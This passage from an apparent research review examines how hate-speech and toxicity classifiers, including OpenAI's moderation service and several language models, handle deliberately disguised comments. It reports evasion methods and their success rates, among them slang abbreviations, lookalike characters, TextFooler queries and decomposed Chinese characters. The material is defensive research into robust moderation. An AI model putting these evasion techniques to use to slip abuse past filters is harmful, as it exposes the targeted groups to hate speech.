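| Abbreviation or slang | "BTM" for "bite me" | 50.9% | 51.0% | 56.0% | 80.6% |
| Authority | An expert's self-introduction added to the comment | 66.4% | 84.5% | 71.9% | 92.2% |
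| Distraction | Random harmless words before the comment | 64.4% | 81.1% | 75.7% | 90.2% |
| Average | | 64.7% | 62.5% | 62.8% | 86.5% |

The three existing detectors scored about 87%, 84% and 89% on unaltered comments, judging by the percentage drops Kang and colleagues report. Six other detectors averaged between 55% and 64% on altered comments. Most detectors scored highest on the two types of alteration that leave the insult spelled normally and only add text around it. One of the six, the multilingual version of Detoxify, scored 82.5% on homoglyphs, far above any other existing detector. Its tokeniser may convert many variant characters to ordinary letters, which would have the same effect as the cleaning rules described earlier.

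Abbreviations were the hardest type on average, and no existing detector scored above 58.4% on them. Readers are also most likely to misunderstand this type, because someone who has never seen "BTM" won't know that it is rude. Three students rated how well a sample of the altered texts kept their meaning and gave an average of 0.88 out of 1, but Kang and colleagues don't break this down by type.

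These scores are lower than a site should expect on altered comments in general, because DynEscape consists of comments that had already evaded a detector. The scores also combine missed toxic comments with harmless ones wrongly flagged, so a detector that flagged nothing would score about 50%, as would one that flagged everything. For abbreviations, missed toxic comments are the more likely error, because the alteration removes the word that shows the comment is toxic.

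### Training on one type and testing on the others

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT separately on each of nine perturbation types and tested each classifier on all nine. Each did well on its own type but worse on almost all the others, and on many it did no better than guessing. In a related experiment, BERT classifiers averaged 84% on the first type they learned, so the largest drops must have been over 30 percentage points.

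Two experiments described earlier gave more encouraging results, but the attack on the AT2 classifier used only edits of kinds it had seen in training, and the noise in the toxic comments of *From Hero to Zéroe* was mild. DynEscape's edits target the words that matter for classification, and the types of edit have little in common once a tokeniser has split the words, so learning the fragments of "i#dio!t" does not help a classifier recognise "BTM".

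The design may exaggerate how poorly classifiers transfer between types of perturbation. Each classifier was trained on fewer than 2,600 texts, apparently all altered in the same way. Augmentation normally keeps the original comments, from which the classifier learns to recognise hostility in the words that an evader leaves alone. A classifier trained on originals plus one type of perturbation would probably transfer better, though Kang and colleagues don't report a test of this.

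BERT can easily learn all nine perturbation types together. Kang and colleagues trained one classifier on the whole dataset, and it averaged 85.9%. A developer who can anticipate nine kinds of alteration should therefore train on all of them.

### Learning one type after another

Evaders invent new alterations over time, so a developer can't include every type in the training data from the start. The simplest response is to continue training the existing classifier on examples of the newest type. This tends to cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. An earlier paper, *Toxicity Detection towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations* (2024), describes the task as domain-incremental learning. The labels ("toxic" or "not toxic") stay the same while the form of the text keeps changing.

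ContiGuard adds three things to ordinary training: hints from a language model, a method for sorting useful features from useless ones, and a small store of old examples. For each new type, it works as follows:

1. The program sends the altered comment to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and asks for its probable meaning and any signs of toxicity. The prompt also asks how the model will look for these and why.
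2. BERT converts the comment and the hints into two vectors, and the program blends them.
3. The program measures how much each number in the blended vector contributes to the "toxic" and "not toxic" scores. A number that pushes both scores in the same direction doesn't help to tell the classes apart. An extra loss term trains the classifier to give a neutral answer when it receives only such numbers.
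4. A second loss term reverses the sign of every number in the vector and requires the classifier to give the correct label anyway. The aim is to make the decision depend less on the vector's exact direction.
5. The program mixes a few stored examples of earlier types into the training data. A third loss term keeps their vectors close to the ones the previous version of the classifier produced.

If **x** is the comment's vector and **a** the vector of the hints, the blend in step 2 is

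$$\mathbf{f} = \frac{\mathbf{x} + w\,\mathbf{a}}{1 + w}$$

A small network computes the weight *w*, which always lies between 0 and 1, from the differences between the two vectors. The hints can therefore make up at most half of the blend, which limits the effect of a wrong interpretation by GPT-4o-mini.

The mathematics of steps 3 and 4 doesn't quite work as printed. Kang and colleagues describe the contributions in step 3 as changes in the probability of each class. The two classes' probabilities add up to 1, so no number can raise both or lower both. The program presumably uses the raw scores before they are converted to probabilities. The printed formula in step 4 uses a linear classifier, which can't correctly label both a vector and its mirror image in both classes. The actual classifier has two layers, so it may be able to.

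### What ContiGuard gained

Kang and colleagues introduced the nine types in four different orders and averaged the results. The table shows accuracy after one, three and nine types. The scores appear to cover the types introduced up to that point.

| Training method | After 1 type | After 3 types | After 9 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data together | 84.1% | 85.4% | 85.9% |
| Newest type only | 84.2% | 76.5% | 78.3% |
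| GEM, the best existing continual method | 83.9% | 78.4% | 81.0% |
| ContiGuard | 87.2% | 86.2% | 86.5% |
| ContiGuard without hints | 83.1% | 80.5% | 82.0% |
| ContiGuard without stored examples | 87.2% | 83.2% | 84.7% |

Training only on the newest perturbation type caused clear forgetting. Accuracy fell by almost eight points between the first and third types, while the classifier trained on all the data improved slightly, so the difficulty of the later types can't explain the drop alone. The final score also varied more with the order of the types, from 74.1% to 80.5% with this method compared with 85.7% to 87.6% with ContiGuard.

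The hints from GPT-4o-mini helped more than any other part. Removing them lowered the final score by 4.5 points, compared with 1.8 for the stored examples and 0.8 for all the feature sorting in steps 3 and 4. GPT-4o-mini alone classified only 69.5% of the altered comments correctly, down from 85.8% before alteration. Its hints could still help because a model can recover part of a garbled comment and still misclassify it, and BERT had labelled examples to learn how much weight to give the hints.

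Kang and colleagues emphasise that ContiGuard did better than training on all the data together. The margin averaged 0.6 points and was below 0.05 in two of the four orders. ContiGuard also had the advantage of hints, which the joint training apparently lacked. Without hints, ContiGuard scored almost four points lower than joint training. Apart from the hints, a site that can store its old training texts and occasionally retrain from scratch therefore has little reason to adopt the more complicated method. The altered copies need hardly any storage, because a program can recreate them from the originals.

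Retraining a classifier this small is also quick. With a fifth of the training texts, or about 500 per type, ContiGuard trained in roughly nine minutes per type and still performed well. Calling GPT-4o-mini for every comment on a live site is the expensive part. Kang and colleagues tested a version that uses hints only during training and can process about 220 comments a second.

### ContiGuard on NoisyHate

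Kang and colleagues also tested ContiGuard on NoisyHate, which contains misspellings written by people. The best detector in the original NoisyHate study had an accuracy of 67.2%, and GPT-4o-mini reached 80.1%. ContiGuard did better than both, and better than it had on DynEscape. The version without live hints also beat GPT-4o-mini.

Training on between 20% and 60% of DynEscape gave higher scores on NoisyHate than training on the full dataset. Kang and colleagues attribute this to NoisyHate's milder alterations. A classifier that has seen too many extreme examples may overfit to them. This gives developers a reason to match the noise level in the training copies to what people on the site write, rather than making the copies as difficult as possible.

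The result is good evidence that training on machine-made copies can help a classifier handle human misspellings. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar alterations, because ContiGuard had already trained on the repeated letters, inserted symbols and lookalikes that people use. Both datasets also start from Jigsaw comments, so the topics and writing style were familiar. Kang and colleagues don't report a direct test, which would train the classifier on eight types of alteration and test it on the ninth. Their method allows the classifier to be updated sooner after a new alteration appears, but someone still has to notice the alteration and collect or generate examples.

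### OpenAI's moderation service after an update

Most sites don't train their own classifiers, so their protection depends on what a provider offers. Perspective API was still operating in early December 2026 but was due to close at the end of the month. Jigsaw stopped considering requests for access or higher usage limits in February and isn't helping users move to another service. It attributes the closure partly to lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

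Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, compared OpenAI's older moderation model, text-moderation, with the September 2024 version of its replacement, omni-moderation. They reran HateBench, a 2025 benchmark that attacks detectors with hate speech written by language models.

The table shows attack success rates on the benchmark's original set of 120 texts. The older model's figures come from the 2025 study. For the last column, Becker and colleagues read ten successful alterations per attack and judged whether each was still as hateful as the original and aimed at the same group.

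| Attack | Older model | Newer model | Newer model: equally hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (letter edits) | 72.8% | 71.1% | 8 of 10 |
| TextBugger (letter edits and near-synonyms) | 83.3% | 77.2% | 8 of 10 |
| PWWS (WordNet synonyms) | 90.3% | 86.0% | 8 of 10 |
| TextFooler (embedding neighbours) | 97.4% | 99.1% | 7 of 10 |
| TextFooler, leaving the names of groups unchanged | 95.5% | 82.5% | 10 of 10 |
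| Paraphrase by a language model | 93.9% | 92.0% | 7 of 10 |

The newer model did better against five of the six attacks, but most of the differences are small. Its percentages are consistent with a test set of about 114 texts, so a gap of 1.7 points is only two texts. Becker and colleagues also repeated the attacks on TweetHate, an open model they ran themselves, and their results differed from the 2025 figures by up to five points. Only the 13-point gap for the restricted version of TextFooler is clearly larger than that variation.

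Even that gap may be overstated, because the choice of texts put the older model at a disadvantage. The 2025 study counted any hate score below 0.37 as a successful evasion, but it included texts that the older model scored as low as 0.055. Six of the 120 texts scored below 0.37 before anyone altered them, and others may have been only just above it.

Becker and colleagues drew a new set of 120 texts without this fault. Attack success rates against the newer model on these texts were on average 6.1 points lower than those against the older model on the original set. But the rates also fell by 4.3 points for TweetHate and 7.2 for Perspective, so the change of texts could explain most or all of the improvement. OpenAI's service has probably become somewhat more robust, but this experiment can't show by how much.

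### Altered texts that no longer express hate

The unrestricted TextFooler attack was the only one that did better against the newer model, and some of its successes may not be classifier errors. In three of the ten texts that Becker and colleagues read, TextFooler had changed the word for the targeted group. These texts were still abusive but no longer clearly targeted a protected group, so a hate speech classifier could reasonably let them pass. A toxicity classifier with a broader definition should still flag them.

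Becker and colleagues found the same problem with paraphrases. It was worst in those that got past Perspective, where only three of ten were still as hateful as the originals. The researchers suspect that the paraphrasing model's safety training made it soften the texts. As with ToxicTrap's output, such texts inflate the attack success rate and would carry the wrong label if added to the training data.

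The restricted attack avoids most of these errors, so its 82.5% is the most informative figure for the newer model. DeepWordBug's 71.1% also matters because letter edits are easy to make and usually leave a text readable. If eight in ten of its successes are valid, about 57% of the texts were hateful and got past the newer model, but this estimate is rough because only ten texts were checked.

These attacks assume that the evader can test hundreds of versions of a text. TextFooler needed an average of 310 queries per text against omni-moderation. When Becker and colleagues instead prepared the altered text on an imitation of the detector and submitted it once, the success rate on the original set was between 22% and 33%, compared with 99% for TextFooler with direct access. Limiting how many variants of a comment one account can submit would remove much of the attacker's advantage without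 changing the classifier. This is close to the third defence that Hosseini and colleagues suggested in 2017.

### Letters matter more than slang in one test

*Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* compares six kinds of noise on the same 3,000 tweets. RoBERTa-OTA is RoBERTa with an extra attention layer and a small graph that describes five categories of hate speech. The table gives F1 at the highest level of each kind of noise.

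| Noise | RoBERTa | RoBERTa-OTA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| 15% of characters deleted | 76.2% | 79.6% |
| 15% of characters substituted | 79.0% | 81.8% |
| 15% of extra characters inserted | 81.2% | 85.8% |
| 30% of words deleted | 87.1% | 87.8% |
| Abbreviations, 30% level | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| Slang, 30% level | 97.5% | 98.5% |

Character noise did more damage than word deletion at twice the rate. This is expected with subword tokenisation, because a few scattered edits can break most of the words in a tweet, whereas deletion leaves the remaining words intact.

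With slang, RoBERTa's accuracy was the same at the 10%, 20% and 30% levels, and differed from its accuracy on clean text by 0.03 points, or one tweet in 3,000. This is weak evidence that RoBERTa resists slang, because the program probably found few words that it could replace. In DynEscape, where the program had about 80,600 abbreviations and slang terms and the researchers kept the ones that worked, this type of perturbation was the hardest for existing detectors. The threat from slang depends on whether it replaces the words that determine the label.

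The five categories are hate based on age, ethnicity, gender, religion and "other", with no category for harmless text. The scores therefore measure how well the model identifies the kind of hate in a tweet. A tweet can look much less hateful and still keep its category, so the scores are little help in estimating how many disguised tweets a filter would miss.

The better results under noise are more likely to come from the extra attention layer and the larger final network than from the graph. *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* credits the graph, on the grounds that it supplies knowledge about hate speech when the spelling is corrupted. But as the paper describes the network, the graph's input is five fixed descriptions, one per category, so it adds the same 32 numbers to every tweet, which can't help identify a garbled word. Neither model was trained on noisy text, so the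 test doesn't show how much augmentation would add.

### Why letter swaps don't carry over to Chinese

The perturbations so far all alter letters or words in a language with an alphabet and spaces, and Chinese has neither. Most Chinese words are one or two characters long, so editing a single character removes or replaces a large part of the word. Swapping two characters can also produce a different word, which a reader would not correct as easily as "idoit". For example, reversing 蜜蜂 ("bee") gives 蜂蜜 ("honey").

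*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) studies two alterations based on the shape of Chinese characters, many of which consist of simpler parts. Decomposition writes these parts as separate characters, so 加 ("add") becomes 力口. Cross-script substitution replaces the parts with similar shapes from other writing systems, so 加 becomes カロ, two Japanese letters. In both cases, readers can put the parts back together, but a model receives two unrelated characters. Other researchers have studied replacing a character with one that sounds the same.

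Two people, shown 572 altered forms without the rest of the sentence, identified the original character 99% of the time. The separate percentages for the two methods imply that only about 30 of the forms used other scripts, so the evidence is much stronger for decomposition. Wang and colleagues had also removed forms they found hard to read.

Twelve language models then each labelled 980 texts, in original and altered versions, as hostile to a group, abusive, benign or dependent on context. Some tests presented the text as an image. Across 176,916 comparisons, the share of harmful texts the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of other texts they wrongly judged harmful rose by 4.7 percentage points.

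The models kept 75.7% of the decisions they had got right on the original text. They had labelled about half of the original texts correctly. For every 100 texts, roughly 12 correct answers became wrong and 7 wrong ones became correct, so overall accuracy fell by only 5.0 points. Many of the texts were evidently borderline, and two annotators who labelled them independently agreed only modestly before they settled their differences.

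The models kept fewer of their correct decisions when only the words that determined the label were altered (77.3%) than when only the other words were (81.6%). When both were altered, they kept 68.3%, and the share of harmful texts they missed rose by 12.5 points. This matches the results for English, where disguising the insult matters most, but the surrounding words also help a model interpret a garbled word.

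The models differ greatly from one another, which the averages do not show. The next table shows how many of five models' correct decisions stayed correct when the whole text was altered. These results use plain text and a smaller set of 157 examples.

| Model | Decomposition | Cross-script substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 98.1% | 91.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85.6% | 66.7% |
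| GPT-5.5 | 83.0% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.2% | 48.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.3% | 62.8% |

Gemini's result shows that a general language model can read most of these forms without special training. Warning GPT-5.5 in the prompt that the text might be disguised raised its figure for cross-script substitution from 66.7% to 76.8%. Across all 12 models and all amounts of alteration, the same warning raised retention by only 1.0 point for decomposition and 1.4 points for cross-script substitution. Showing the text as an image made cross-script forms easier to read on average and decomposed forms harder.

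Wang and colleagues didn't test augmentation. Augmenting data for a Chinese classifier would require a table of character parts and lookalikes in place of TextAttack's letter edits. A cleaning program could also reverse some of the changes by recombining the parts. The rise in false alarms is a reason to alter harmless training texts too. Wang and colleagues point out that mixed scripts, dialect spellings and creative typography are not harmful in themselves and advise against treating unusual characters as a sign of harm.
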